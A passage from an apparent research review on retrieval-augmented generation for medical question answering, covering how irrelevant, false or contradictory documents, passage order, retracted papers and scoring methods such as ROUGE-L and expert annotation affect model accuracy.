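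The order of the passages also seems to matter. Xiong and colleagues grouped the literature questions by where the key abstract appeared in the prompt. GPT-3.5 was most accurate when it was near the beginning or the end and least accurate when it was in the middle, a pattern known as "lost in the middle". But the retriever set the order, not the researchers, so the questions with the key abstract in the middle were also those that the search had handled less well, and they may have been harder. The key abstract also came first for about 80% of the 500 PubMedQA questions, which leaves only about 100 questions for all the other positions.

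### Mixing useful and useless documents

In another MedRGB test, Ngo and colleagues controlled the share of useful documents. They counted documents retrieved for the question as useful and those retrieved for a different question as useless. In the prompt, they warned the model that some documents might be irrelevant, asked it to identify them, and allowed it to reply that it had insufficient information. The results below are for GPT-4o-mini with five documents.

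| Useful documents | MedQA, correct | MedQA, "insufficient" | PubMedQA, correct | PubMedQA, "insufficient" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 54.6% | 31.7% | 0.8% | 97.2% |
| 1 of 5 | 68.1% | 10.1% | 35.2% | 14.2% |
| 2 of 5 | 72.4% | 3.6% | 51.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 5 | 72.6% | 1.8% | 51.8% | 2.2% |
| 4 of 5 | 74.0% | 1.2% | 57.6% | 1.4% |
| 5 of 5 | 73.3% | 1.1% | 60.6% | 1.8% |

With only useless documents, the model declined to answer almost a third of the MedQA questions. It got 80% of the rest right, about the same as the 79.2% it got right on all the questions without documents. Declining is useful if a model does it mainly on questions it would get wrong, but here it seems to have declined regardless of whether it would have answered correctly. Ngo and colleagues give the example of a question about a young woman with hives. Without documents, the model correctly chose to treat the symptoms,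 but with five useless documents it declined to choose, citing a lack of information.

The PubMedQA results are more worrying for medical use. With five useless documents, the model answered only 2% of the questions incorrectly because it declined nearly all the rest. When one of the five was useful, it declined 14% and answered 51% incorrectly, so a single document on the right subject was enough to make the model answer, often wrongly.

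A longer prompt also changed how often the model declined to answer. With 20 useless documents instead of five, GPT-4o-mini declined only 3% of the MedQA questions and answered 73.4% correctly. A hospital therefore couldn't treat "insufficient information" as a consistent sign that the model can't answer correctly.

Even when all five documents were useful, GPT-4o-mini scored 73.3% on MedQA, compared with 77.1% under the simpler prompt. It rarely declined to answer in this condition, so the extra task of sorting the documents probably lowered its accuracy. It also rejected about half of the useful documents as irrelevant, and with 20 documents it rejected 87%. Ngo and colleagues suggest that models apply a stricter standard when they have no useless documents for comparison. The model may also have often been right, since no one had checked that the documents retrieved for a question helped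 to answer it.

With four useful and 16 useless documents, GPT-4o-mini scored 54.2% on PubMedQA, 7 points higher than with no documents. GPT-3.5 gained 9 points in the same condition. The prompt warned both models about irrelevant documents, which may explain why these mixtures did less harm than the unrelated documents in the test by Nourbakhsh and colleagues.

### Passages written for the question

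The most helpful passages in these experiments were generated by a model rather than retrieved. In the experiment by Frisoni and colleagues, Llama 2 scored 52.6% on MedQA when given five passages that PMC-LLaMA wrote for each question, compared with 37.2% when given passages from MedWiki.

In the same experiment, most of the benefit disappeared when the system had to search for the written passages. Frisoni and colleagues added these passages, including those for the test questions, to an index of MedWiki and let the system search the combined collection. Llama 2 then scored only 40.8%. Zephyr scored 51.2%, compared with 59.7% when the written passages were in the prompt. Frisoni and colleagues attribute the loss to the retriever and the splitting of passages into smaller pieces.

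Zephyr also made poor use of the text. GPT-4 Turbo examined 50 MedQA questions that Zephyr had got wrong with both kinds of passage, and judged that the written passages supported the correct answer in 59% of cases and the retrieved ones in 32%. If these judgements are right, Zephyr often chose a wrong option even when the passage supported the correct one.

The comparison between written and retrieved text is unfair, however, because PMC-LLaMA was given the answer options for three of its five passages, whereas the MedWiki search used only the question. One PMC-LLaMA passage, for a question about a woman with a bleeding disorder, describes von Willebrand disease and then rules out the other three options, haemophilia A, lupus anticoagulant and protein C deficiency. Such a passage reveals the model's answer even after explicit guesses are removed.

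A single passage written with the answer options in view raised Llama 2 to 48.5%, about three-quarters of the full gain. Replacing two of five such passages with broader ones, written without the options, raised the score slightly, from 51.2% to 52.6%. Results with only the broader passages would have shown how much the options mattered, but Frisoni and colleagues did not report them.

PMC-LLaMA had also been trained on practice questions from MedQA and MedMCQA, so it had learned the kinds of questions on these exams and how their answers are usually justified. Searching an encyclopedia or textbook doesn't provide this advantage. Frisoni and colleagues didn't test PMC-LLaMA's own answers, which would have shown whether the readers were merely adopting its choices, because the model can read only about 2,000 tokens. In MIRAGE, it scored 44.4% on MedQA without passages, below Llama 2's score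 with PMC-LLaMA's passages, so copying is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Newer models gained less from the passages. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters gained 2.5 points on MedQA, from 60.6% to 63.1%, but this could be due to chance. It gained 0.5 points on MedMCQA and lost 0.9 on MMLU. Frisoni and colleagues think Llama 3 had already learned much of what the passages contained. Phi-3-mini, a smaller model from the same period, still gained 9.6 points on MedQA but less than 1 point on each of the other two exams.

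Passages written by a model also lack one of the main advantages of retrieved text. They contain only what the model learned in training, including any errors, and a clinician can't trace their claims to a source.

### When a document is false

When a model relies on the supplied passages, the accuracy of its answers depends on their quality. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes three kinds of conflict. Retrieval can cause two of them: the supplied text may contradict what the model learned in training, or two supplied texts may contradict each other. In the third, the model's own knowledge is inconsistent, so that rewording a question changes the answer.

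Ngo and colleagues tested the first kind by having GPT-4o change a detail in each document so that it supported a wrong answer to a smaller question about that document. They told the models that some documents might contain errors and asked them to point these out. When all five documents were false, GPT-4o-mini identified 10% to 14% of them and Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters 8% to 14%, depending on the question set. Both models also accepted nearly all true documents, so they mostly treated whatever they received as correct.

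The exam scores barely reflected this. GPT-4o-mini scored 71.4% on MedQA whether it was given five true documents or five false ones, because the altered detail often had no bearing on the exam question. On the smaller questions, its score fell from 85% to 7%. On PubMedQA, where the answer depends more on the documents, accuracy fell from 59.4% to 40.8%. So a system can do well on an exam while repeating false statements from its sources.

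Ngo and colleagues also found that models did better with false documents than with useless ones, and concluded that the models were using the false text to improve their answers. But only the prompt with useless documents gave the model the option to reply that it had insufficient information, and GPT-4o-mini did so for almost a third of the MedQA questions. Those replies could account for most of the difference.

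*HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of documents that contradict each other. Its dataset has 81 yes/no health questions, such as whether coffee can help with weight loss, and 920 document pairs. In each pair, one document supports the correct answer, as determined by scientific evidence, and the other supports the opposite. The documents average 2,347 words, far longer than a typical retrieved passage.

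| Reader | No document | Correct document | Incorrect document | Correct, then incorrect | Incorrect, then correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 97.5% | 64.5% | 94.5% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 80.2% | 95.5% | 42.3% | 83.3% | 78.8% |
| Meditron3 (8B) | 82.4% | 91.1% | 60.8% | 79.6% | 79.8% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 77.9% | 70.0% | 37.8% | 59.6% | 54.4% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 83.3% | 76.7% | 54.7% | 66.0% | 68.5% |

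With a correct document, at least 89% of GPT-4o's wrong answers became right. With an incorrect one, at least 17% of GPT-4o's right answers became wrong, as did at least 47% of GPT-4.1-mini's. These figures are minimums because some answers may have changed in the opposite direction. Always answering "no" would be correct in 73.5% of cases, which makes the scores without documents less impressive.

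The prompt told the models to answer from the supplied text, so a model that repeated a false claim was partly following instructions. The results show how much a false document can change an answer under such a prompt, but not how often a model would accept the document if the prompt allowed it to disagree. The 920 cases also reuse the same 81 questions, so the margins of error are wider than they would be for 920 separate questions.

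Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 failed to use the evidence even when the document was correct, and their scores fell by 7 to 8 points. Meditron3, a version of Llama 3.1 with further medical training, gained 9 points. Medical training may therefore help a small model use long medical texts. It did not reliably protect against false ones, since the medical version of Qwen2.5 scored 41.5% with an incorrect document, 13 points lower than the original Qwen2.5.

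When GPT-4o received both documents, it was 13 points more accurate if the correct one came first. Zhang and colleagues reversed the order of the same two texts, so this is stronger evidence of an order effect than the MIRAGE result. Order matters in practice because retrievers usually rank passages by how well they match the question, and a false page can match very well. The effect varied by model, though, and order made no real difference to Meditron3.

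GPT-4o still did better with both documents than with none, in either order. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion using health documents that human assessors had labelled helpful or harmful, and false ones generated by a language model. Deliberately false documents made the answers much less accurate, but the models remained fairly reliable when helpful documents were also present. False claims about COVID-19 misled the models less than other health misinformation did, possibly because they had received safety training on that subject. Supplying several independent sources therefore seems to offer some protection, provided the search finds a good one.

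### Trial evidence for absurd treatments

*Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would object to evidence that no doctor could take seriously. The researchers began with 203 questions from Cochrane reviews, which combine the results of clinical trials. Each question asks whether an outcome was higher, lower or no different with one treatment than with another, and comes with the reports of the relevant trials. The researchers replaced the name of the treatment throughout with a made-up word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a toxic or illicit substance. They left everything else unchanged, including the results.

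They gave these altered reports to nine models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. Without the reports, the models often answered "uncertain" to questions about absurd treatments, so they could detect to some extent that something was wrong. With the reports, they mostly gave the answer that the original trials supported, almost as if the treatment were real. None refused to answer. For toxic substances, up to 80% of the responses showed no sign in their reasoning that the model had detected a problem.

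Asking the models to be sceptical helped only a little. Every model then answered "uncertain" more often for altered treatments than for real ones, but by less than 13 percentage points on average. Larger models did no better than small ones, and neither did a model with medical training. Mo and colleagues also tried warning two small models about implausible evidence, and showing them the answers they had given without the evidence. Both methods made the models slightly more cautious, but the models still tended to accept the reports.

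To examine the model's internal processing, the researchers trained a simple classifier to distinguish real treatments from everyday objects using Qwen2.5's internal values. They then tracked those values for the word "toaster" through an altered trial report. At the first mention, the values were those of an everyday object, but after about six mentions they had become those of a treatment. This did not happen when the word appeared as often in unrelated sentences from trial reports. The model evidently encoded the ordinary meaning of "toaster", but the way the report used the word overrode it.

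The questions ask what the supplied studies found, so a model that reports the findings accurately has arguably done its job. Mo and colleagues accept that models should normally keep to the evidence they receive. But a clinician who read a trial report recommending a poison would warn that it was poisonous, and the models almost never did. A patient who asked about such a treatment would get a confident answer with no warning.

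*Task Matters* (2025), an earlier study of general knowledge, found that models relied on their own knowledge more often when a passage was less plausible. Mo and colleagues' results may differ because they asked about the evidence itself, whereas *Task Matters* asked questions that models were supposed to answer from their own knowledge. The formal style of a trial report may also make a claim more persuasive. If so, models would be more likely to accept errors in medical literature than errors in casual web text.

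### Outdated and retracted papers

Most false text in a medical collection was included without intent to deceive, and some of it was correct when it was written. *Contradictions in Context* (2025) tests models on this problem with questions about medicines, taking the correct answers from brochures of the Therapeutic Goods Administration, the Australian regulator. The models receive PubMed abstracts of different ages, which may disagree with the brochures and with each other. The year of publication matters because an old abstract can look as authoritative as a new one, and a retriever that ranks only by similarity to the question does not favor the newer one.

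Journals retract other papers for serious errors or misconduct. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known retracted articles and asked whether each had been retracted. The models wrongly answered no in 82% to 88% of cases. When they correctly answered yes, the reasons they gave were often wrong, even when detailed. They made only 28 false claims of retraction about 34,070 articles that had not been retracted, so they usually answered no whether or not an article had been retracted.

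Thelwall tested whether models recognise retracted articles, not whether they repeat the findings in their answers. But the experiments with false documents suggest that a model that fails to recognise a retraction will usually rely on the paper's abstract. Whoever maintains the collection therefore needs to remove retracted papers or mark them clearly, or the system has to check their status online. This applies to a medical collection as much as to Wikipedia, because the measures available to a retriever don't distinguish a retracted trial from other professional sources.

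## Free-text answers: overlap scores and expert judgement

A multiple-choice exam question limits the errors a model can make because the prompt includes the right answer, which the model can find by ruling out the other options. A patient who asks how much ibuprofen is safe gives no options, and the reply may contain 20 separate claims. One of them can be false, or all of them can be true while the reply omits the most important warning. A retrieved passage can correct some claims and introduce errors into others in the same answer.

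Researchers score free-text answers either with a formula that compares each one with a reference answer or by asking clinicians to read them. The formula is much cheaper, and most large comparisons use it.

### What word-overlap scores measure

The most common formula in this research is ROUGE-L. It finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has LCS words, then

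precision = LCS / words in the answer

recall = LCS / words in the reference

ROUGE-L = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Researchers usually multiply the result by 100. Suppose the reference is "ibuprofen is not safe in late pregnancy". The answer "ibuprofen is safe in late pregnancy" shares six words with the reference in the same order, so its precision is 6/6, its recall is 6/7, and it scores 92. The answer "avoid this drug during the third trimester" gives the correct advice but shares no words with the reference, so it scores 0.

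Real answers are longer, so the contrast is seldom this extreme, but the weakness remains. *Reinventing Clinical Dialogue* (2025), a survey of medical dialogue systems, warns that a text with a high ROUGE score can omit a critical finding or contain invented facts, and that two clinically identical statements can score very low. Another review, *Natural Language Generation in Healthcare* (2025), says these scores are popular because they are easy to calculate. *Efficient and accurate medical AI*, however, defends ROUGE-L, arguing that correct terms and phrases matter in medicine and that recall shows how much of the reference an answer retains.

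Length also affects the score. A 200-word answer that contained a 67-word reference verbatim would have a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.335, and would score 50 out of 100. Typical values therefore vary widely between datasets. *MORQA* (2025), a benchmark for testing such scores, lists a ROUGE-L of 0.50 for one set of questions and 0.15 for another.

BERTScore, a common alternative, compares vectors that represent the words in context. It can match "third trimester" with "late pregnancy", but it also gives a high similarity score to two sentences that differ only by a missing "not".

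*Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases* used Spearman's rank correlation to compare several scores with physicians' ratings of the same answers. This correlation is 1 if two methods put the answers in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated.

| Method | Correlation with physicians' scores |
|---|---|
| METEOR (word overlap) | 0.24 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.33 |
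| BLEU (word overlap) | 0.36 |
| BERTScore | 0.41 |
| GPT-4 as judge, given the reference answer | 0.76 |

ROUGE-L is therefore a poor guide to whether one answer is better than another. Averages over many answers are more informative, because some of the chance differences in wording cancel out. *Automated Evaluation can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses* (2025) reaches a favourable conclusion about automated scoring after ranking 28 systems that answered patients' questions about their hospital stays. But half of its overall score depends on whether an answer cites the right sentences from the patient's notes, which word overlap doesn't measure.

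### Seven sets of open questions

Nourbakhsh and colleagues used ROUGE-L as their main score for open-ended questions, with the same five models and four sources as in their multiple-choice tests. Five of the seven question sets come from the public, including posts to a Reddit forum where doctors reply, questions about medicines, and conversations with doctors on a consultation website. The other two are MedQuAD, which contains questions and answers from US National Institutes of Health websites, and the BioASQ questions that require a summary.

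The table shows the average ROUGE-L over the seven sets.

| Reader | No passages | PubMed | Textbooks | Yahoo Answers | HealthCareMagic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 13.06 | 14.24 | 13.22 | 12.81 | 12.90 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 14.22 | 14.66 | 14.14 | 14.19 | 14.44 |
| Mistral (7B) | 13.64 | 14.44 | 13.80 | 14.32 | 14.26 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 12.91 | 13.56 | 13.25 | 13.20 | 13.00 |
| Qwen2.5 (72B) | 13.56 | 13.91 | 13.86 | 13.90 | 13.72 |

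The largest gain is 1.18 points, for the smaller Llama model with PubMed. These figures, like the multiple-choice results, seem to use the best retriever for each question set. The same gain is about 0.6 points when averaged over all four retrievers.

About 70% of the 1.18 points comes from BioASQ, which has only 80 of the 5,080 questions but counts for a seventh of the average. Every model gained on BioASQ with PubMed, by 2.3 to 7.1 points. Experts wrote the BioASQ reference answers from PubMed abstracts, so a model that borrows wording from those abstracts will score higher even if its answer is no more accurate. On the other six sets, the averages over the five models are between 12.1 and 12.2 with any of the four sources or none.

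Professional sources and websites for the public therefore led to similar scores, except where the questions came from the professional source. This agrees with the multiple-choice results, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because ROUGE-L could miss a difference between a textbook and an anonymous reply if both led to answers of similar length and style.

Another of their experiments suggests how much style matters. When the prompt for the smaller Llama model contained three example answers instead of one, its ROUGE-L rose from 14.29 to 17.19, a gain more than twice as large as the largest average gain from retrieval. The examples probably showed the model how long its answers should be and how to phrase them, since three examples can't teach it much medicine. With ten examples, the score fell to 8.38.

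The MeQSum question set also seems unsuitable. It consists of long questions from the public that experts shortened, so its reference texts are apparently the shortened questions, not answers. Scores on it are only 5 to 7 and are a poor measure of medical accuracy. Yet MeQSum accounts for half of the smaller Llama model's gain with PubMed on the question sets other than BioASQ.

Retrieval seldom brought answers closer to the reference wording in these results, which don't measure whether it made the answers safer or more dangerous.

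### Consumer questions with human checks

In *Does Domain-Specific Retrieval Augmented Generation Help LLMs Answer Consumer Health Questions?*, Fensore, Carrillo-Larco and colleagues (2025) tested four open models on the part of MedQuAD that comes from the US National Institute of Diabetes and Digestive and Kidney Diseases. They evaluated the answers with overlap scores, judgements by a language model and clinical validation. The models consistently did better without retrieval, on both the automatic scores and the qualitative assessments.

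The search is a likely reason for the loss. Precision among the top five passages was 0.15, so the models received less than one relevant passage per question on average. The baseline may also have had an advantage, because the reference answers come from public government websites that the models probably saw in training. Retrieval was still competitive on agreement with scientific consensus and on reducing harm.

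An earlier study, *Enhancing Large Language Models with Domain-specific Retrieval Augment Generation* (2024), had ten healthcare professionals score answers to 100 questions about eye care on a five-point scale. The system searched about 70,000 documents on ophthalmology, nearly all of them research abstracts. Although the whole collection was on the right subject, retrieval lowered average accuracy from 3.52 to 3.23, a difference larger than chance would explain. Completeness fell from 3.47 to 3.27, which could be chance. The score for attributing claims to evidence rose from 1.86 to 2.48, so the answers were easier to check.

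### Eighteen experts and 80,502 judgements

Neither of these studies shows how the errors arose. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), Kim, Sohn and colleagues had people with medical training check each stage separately: what the retriever found, what the reader cited, and what the answer contained.

The study used 200 questions. Half came from K-QA, a set of questions that patients sent to doctors through an online service. The other half came from MedBullets, a collection of practice questions for the later steps of the US licensing exam, with written explanations. For the patient questions, earlier researchers had marked which statements in the doctor's reply were essential to a complete answer. For the exam-style questions, GPT-4o split the explanations into statements and picked the essential ones. This gave 1,925 essential statements, nearly ten per question.

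GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) answered every question with and without retrieved passages, producing 800 answers. The corpus combined MedRAG's four sources, which include Wikipedia, with 723,000 passages from clinical guidelines and similar material. The retriever, MedCPT, supplied 16 passages per question. It was the most common choice in the 29 medical retrieval papers that Kim and colleagues surveyed. The models were prompted to give numbered references and could cite other sources from memory.

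Eighteen people did the checking. Nine medical students and graduates judged the passages and references, and nine residents and fellows judged the answers. The total of 80,502 counts every small decision, such as whether one passage supports one statement:

| Stage | What the experts compared | Judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 1,925 essential statements with 16 passages each | 30,800 |
| Selection | 1,627 references with 16 passages each | 26,032 |
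| Answer: correctness | each statement in the 800 answers | 15,970 |
| Answer: completeness | 1,925 essential statements with four answers each | 7,700 |

The number of judgements makes the work unusually detailed, but the margins of error depend mainly on the 200 questions.

### What the retriever found

A passage counted as relevant if it fully or partly supported at least one essential statement. For example, a passage that gives Lexapro as a brand name of escitalopram partly supports the statement that the drug is sold as Lexapro and Cipralex. A passage on the right topic that supported no essential statement didn't count. For instance, a passage that advises people with diabetes to limit sweets to once or twice a week doesn't support the statement that they should avoid sweets.

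| Measure | Patient questions | Exam-style questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant passages among the top 16 | 28% | 15% | 22% |
| Questions with no relevant passage among the 16 | 25% | 37% | 31% |
| Questions whose first passage was not relevant | 63% | 82% | 72.5% |
| Essential statements that the 16 passages supported | 40% | 26% | 33% |

The average question thus came with 3.5 relevant passages and 12.5 irrelevant ones. The passages supported only a third of the essential statements, so a model would have had to draw on its training for the rest.

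Results were worse for exam-style questions on every measure. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the detailed case descriptions, which give the retriever many irrelevant things to match. The way essential statements were chosen may also have contributed. GPT-4o picked them from explanations written for students, which often go beyond the answer, so a passage could help in choosing the right option and still support none of the statements.

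These figures help explain the exam results in the corpus comparisons, where it was unclear whether the passages contained the answer. The first passage was relevant for only 37% of the patients' questions, whereas MedRAG's search ranked the right abstract first for about 80% of the PubMedQA questions, so a system that easily finds a known paper may still be poor at finding what a patient needs.

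### What the readers cited

The experts then matched the references in each answer to the retrieved passages. Precision here is the share of cited passages that were relevant, and recall is the share of relevant passages that the model cited.

| Reader | Precision | Recall | Relevant passages cited per answer | Irrelevant passages cited per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41% | 49% | 1.8 | 2.6 |
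| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 43% | 28% | 1.2 | 1.6 |

Both models cited more irrelevant passages than relevant ones, but their precision was nearly twice the 22% or so expected from citing passages at random. GPT-4o cited about half of the relevant passages it received and a fifth of the irrelevant ones. Most of its citations still didn't support an essential statement, because most of the passages in its prompt were irrelevant.

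The experts judged passages against the essential statements, not against each sentence that cited them. An irrelevant passage might still support the minor claim the model attached it to, so this result doesn't mean that more than half of the citations were false.

Sources outside the 16 passages made up 10% of GPT-4o's references and 38% of Llama's. Kim and colleagues searched online for these outside sources and could not find 13% of GPT-4o's and 77% of Llama's, many of which had invented titles or authors. Llama therefore averaged more than one untraceable reference per answer, even with 16 real documents in its prompt. Retrieval alone doesn't ensure that a reader can check an answer, and audits of commercial tools have found the same problem.

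### What happened to the answers

An answer counted as wholly correct only if the experts found no false statement in it. With retrieved passages, the share of wholly correct answers fell from 68% to 62% for GPT-4o and from 39.5% to 38.5% for Llama. The share of statements that were true fell by 1.6 percentage points for GPT-4o and 1.9 for Llama.

The first measure is much stricter because each answer contains about 20 statements. If every statement had a 98% chance of being true, independently of the others, a 20-statement answer would be wholly correct 67% of the time. At 97% per statement, the figure would be 54%. Real errors tend to cluster in the same answers, so the effect is smaller in practice, but a slight increase in false statements can still introduce errors into many answers.

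The 6-point loss amounts to 12 answers out of 200. If the two runs are treated as separate samples, a difference has to exceed about 9 points to fall outside the 95% range. A paired calculation would need the number of answers that changed from incorrect to correct and the number that changed the other way, which Kim and colleagues did not publish. In that calculation, the loss would exceed chance only if about 38 or fewer answers changed in total, for example 25 that became incorrect and 13 that became correct. More may well have changed, since both models generated text with some randomness. The result is good evidence that this system did not greatly improve correctness, but weaker evidence that it reduced it.

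By contrast, *RAG-X* (2026), which presents a method for diagnosing such systems, cites meta-analyses with an odds ratio of 1.35 in favour of retrieval. Applied to GPT-4o's 68%, that ratio would raise the share of correct answers to about 74%, a gain as large as the loss that Kim and colleagues observed. Differences between the collections may explain part of the disagreement. Many of the surveyed systems search only clinical guidelines, often on a single subject, where relevant passages should be easier to find than in a collection of 55 million.

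To connect the errors with the passages, Kim and colleagues grouped the statements in the retrieval answers by the kind of source the model cited. The table shows the percentage of statements that were true.

| Source cited for the statement | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 (8B) |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant retrieved passage | 97.1% | 93.8% |
| Irrelevant retrieved passage | 95.2% | 85.5% |
| Source from the model's memory | 96.4% | 85.0% |

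Llama's statements were false more than twice as often when they cited an irrelevant passage as when they cited a relevant one. GPT-4o's accuracy varied much less with the passage cited, probably because it could get most of the facts right without retrieval. But these groups contain different statements on different questions. Relevant passages may be easier to find for common facts, which models also tend to get right without help, so we can't conclude from the table that the irrelevant passages caused the errors.

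The completeness results are more comparable, because Kim and colleagues checked for the same essential statements in the answers with and without passages. Each cell gives the percentage of these statements that the answers covered, first without passages and then with them.

| The essential statement was | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 (8B) |
|---|---|---|
| supported by a passage that the model cited | 68.2 → 71.7 | 50.5 → 56.9 |
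| supported only by passages that the model did not cite | 65.3 → 60.6 | 57.2 → 56.0 |
| not supported by any passage | 64.2 → 62.1 | 51.3 → 44.8 |

The gains in the first row probably overstate the benefit. A model is more likely to cite a passage that supports a fact if its answer includes that fact, so the facts in this row are more likely to be ones the model included. The second row has the opposite bias.

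The third row doesn't have this problem, because the grouping depends only on what the retriever found. In this row the passages could not help, and both models left out essential facts that they had included when answering without passages. Llama lost at least one in eight of those it had given. Since about two-thirds of all essential statements had no support in the passages, this loss could easily outweigh the gains elsewhere. Over all essential statements, coverage fell by 0.4 points for GPT-4o and 5.4 points for Llama.

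The models also answered the full set of MedBullets questions as an ordinary exam. With retrieved passages, GPT-4o's accuracy went from 71.1% to 70.5%, which looks like no effect, while Llama's fell from 49.4% to 45.8%. GPT-4o's exam score doesn't reflect the change in its written answers, where 12 fewer out of 200 were error-free with passages.

### How the passages misled the models

Kim and colleagues also read answers that had become less accurate with retrieval. Several errors came from numbers in the passages that didn't apply to the question. GPT-4o on its own judged a prolactin level of 28 ng/mL to be normal, but with retrieval it called the level abnormal, apparently because one passage gave an upper limit of 25 for a different context. When a patient asked for the safest amount of Advil (ibuprofen) to take at one time, the model with retrieval answered 400 mg. Several retrieved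 studies had used that amount as the standard single dose but had not tested whether it was the safest.

Accurate passages could have caused these errors. The upper limit of 25 may have been right for the patients in that passage, and the studies did use 400 mg. Checking source quality would not have prevented the mistakes, because the reader had to notice that each passage was about a different question from the one asked.

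Retrieved passages could also change how a model interpreted a question. One patient asked how long this year's flu usually lasts. Both models described how long a person is ill when they answered without retrieval, but wrote about the length of the flu season when the prompt included passages about past epidemics.

### How far to trust the judgements

Two experts independently labelled part of the material so that Kim and colleagues could measure agreement. They used Krippendorff's alpha:

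α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.93 for matching references to passages, 0.76 for relevance and 0.74 for completeness, but only 0.51 for whether a statement was true, with a 95% interval of 0.37 to 0.64.

The alpha of 0.51 is low partly because false statements were rare. If 93% of the statements were true, two people labelling at random in those proportions would disagree on 13% of them. An alpha of 0.51 would then mean that two clinicians disagreed on about 6%. That is still about three times the effect of retrieval, which changed the share of true statements by less than 2 percentage points.

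Kim and colleagues argue that the comparison is still reliable because the same person judged all four answers to each question. A strict or lenient judge would shift all four scores, but the differences between them would remain. However, a judge could still miss an error in one answer and catch a similar one in another. Such errors add noise, which is another reason to treat the 6-point loss as uncertain. The judges' specialties were also narrow for questions that ranged from skin disease to mental health. Four of the nine judges were in ophthalmology, three in emergency medicine, one in dermatology and one in rehabilitation.

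The scoring treats all false statements alike, so a dangerous dose counts the same as a wrong detail about how a drug works. This is common in the field. In the review *Retrieval-augmented generation in medicine*, Yang (2026) found that human evaluation focuses on accuracy, completeness, relevance and fluency, and gives too little attention to bias and safety.

GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 both date from 2024. A current model would probably make fewer errors with irrelevant passages, as GPT-4o did compared with Llama. But the retrieval results don't depend on which model reads the passages, so any model given these 16 passages would have had support for the same third of the essential statements.

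Those results depend on the retriever, and the experts judged passages from only one, MedCPT. It was trained on PubMed searches, which are usually much shorter than a patient's story or an exam case. Kim and colleagues also tried BM25 and a newer dense retriever, Qwen3-Embedding, but compared the three only on Llama's exam scores. On a sample of 500 MedQA questions, Llama scored 67.2% without passages. With 16 passages, it scored 66.0% using MedCPT, 65.4% using Qwen3-Embedding and 61.0% using BM25. No retriever was best on all five exams. Nobody compared the three on patients' questions, where a better search might still have found more of the essential facts. Kim and colleagues had more success filtering the passages and rewriting the questions.

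### Wikipedia's part in the results

Wikipedia supplied about 54% of the passages in this corpus, so the expert labels could have shown directly whether its text is less useful than medical literature. But Kim and colleagues did not break down relevance by source in the paper or its supplement. The 22% is an average over five kinds of text, so it doesn't show how many of the relevant passages came from Wikipedia.

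When a patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious between people, the retriever returned text about the comic-book character Poison Ivy and a 1992 film of the same name. Llama then described the character. Those passages almost certainly came from Wikipedia, since the other sources are medical. A collection limited to medicine would have prevented this mistake, but not the ones about prolactin and ibuprofen.

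However, the annotators' training material includes two passages that appear to come from Wikipedia, and each fully supports an essential statement. The passage on ivermectin supports the statement that permethrin cream treats scabies, and the one on the heart's Purkinje fibres supports the statement that conduction through the heart is fastest in the Purkinje system.

Kim and colleagues plan to release all the annotations once a journal accepts the paper. Each passage in their prompts came with details of its source. If the release includes those details, readers could easily calculate the share of relevant passages from Wikipedia, PubMed, the textbooks and the guidelines.

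## Filtering passages, rewriting queries and retrieving only when needed

Expert annotations by Kim and colleagues showed that the search returned few relevant passages and that the models often cited irrelevant ones. Fixing each fault separately tests whether it lowered the score. If the score rises when only the query is improved, the search was at fault. If removing irrelevant passages raises it, those passages were distracting the model. But most of these fixes also use more computation, which can raise the score by itself.

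### A filter and a second search

Kim and colleagues trained their filter, a copy of Llama 3.1 (8B), on 3,200 pairs of questions and passages that their experts had labelled. Given a question and one passage, it outputs "yes" if the passage contains supporting evidence. In cross-validation, 59% of the passages it kept were relevant, and it kept 66% of all the relevant ones. At those rates, the filter would cut the 16 passages for an average question to about 2.3 relevant and 1.6 irrelevant ones, removing a third of the relevant passages and most of the irrelevant ones.

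Without training on the expert labels, the same model had a precision of 48% and a recall of 57%. GPT-4o, also untrained for the task, had a precision of 70% but a recall of only 32%.

The second repair has the retriever search with the model's own answer instead of the question. The model writes this answer step by step, before it sees any passages. For a long patient description, the answer should leave out irrelevant details and name the likely disease. For a short question, it adds medical terms that the question lacks. On MedQA, the filter accepted 32% of the passages found with the new queries, compared with 13% of those found with the original questions.

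If the first answer is wrong, this method makes the retriever look for passages about the wrong diagnosis. The model also sees the answer options when it writes the first answer, so the query can include the exact words of an option. Patients' questions come without options, so the method may help less with those.

### What each repair did alone

Kim and colleagues tested the repairs on up to 500 questions from each of five sets. Two of the sets, MMLU-Pro and MedXpertQA, are harder than the usual exams. MMLU-Pro is a version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, and experts score only about 42% on MedXpertQA's specialist questions. The table shows Llama's accuracy with 32 passages, in percent.

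| Question set | No passages | Plain retrieval | Filter only | New query only | Both repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 67.2 | 63.6 | 70.2 | 73.0 | 74.0 |
| MMLU | 73.8 | 73.8 | 76.0 | 77.2 | 80.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 62.0 | 64.2 | 60.2 | 61.8 | 63.1 |
| MedMCQA | 52.8 | 62.0 | 63.4 | 63.0 | 64.8 |
| MedXpertQA | 13.6 | 18.0 | 17.2 | 18.6 | 21.8 |

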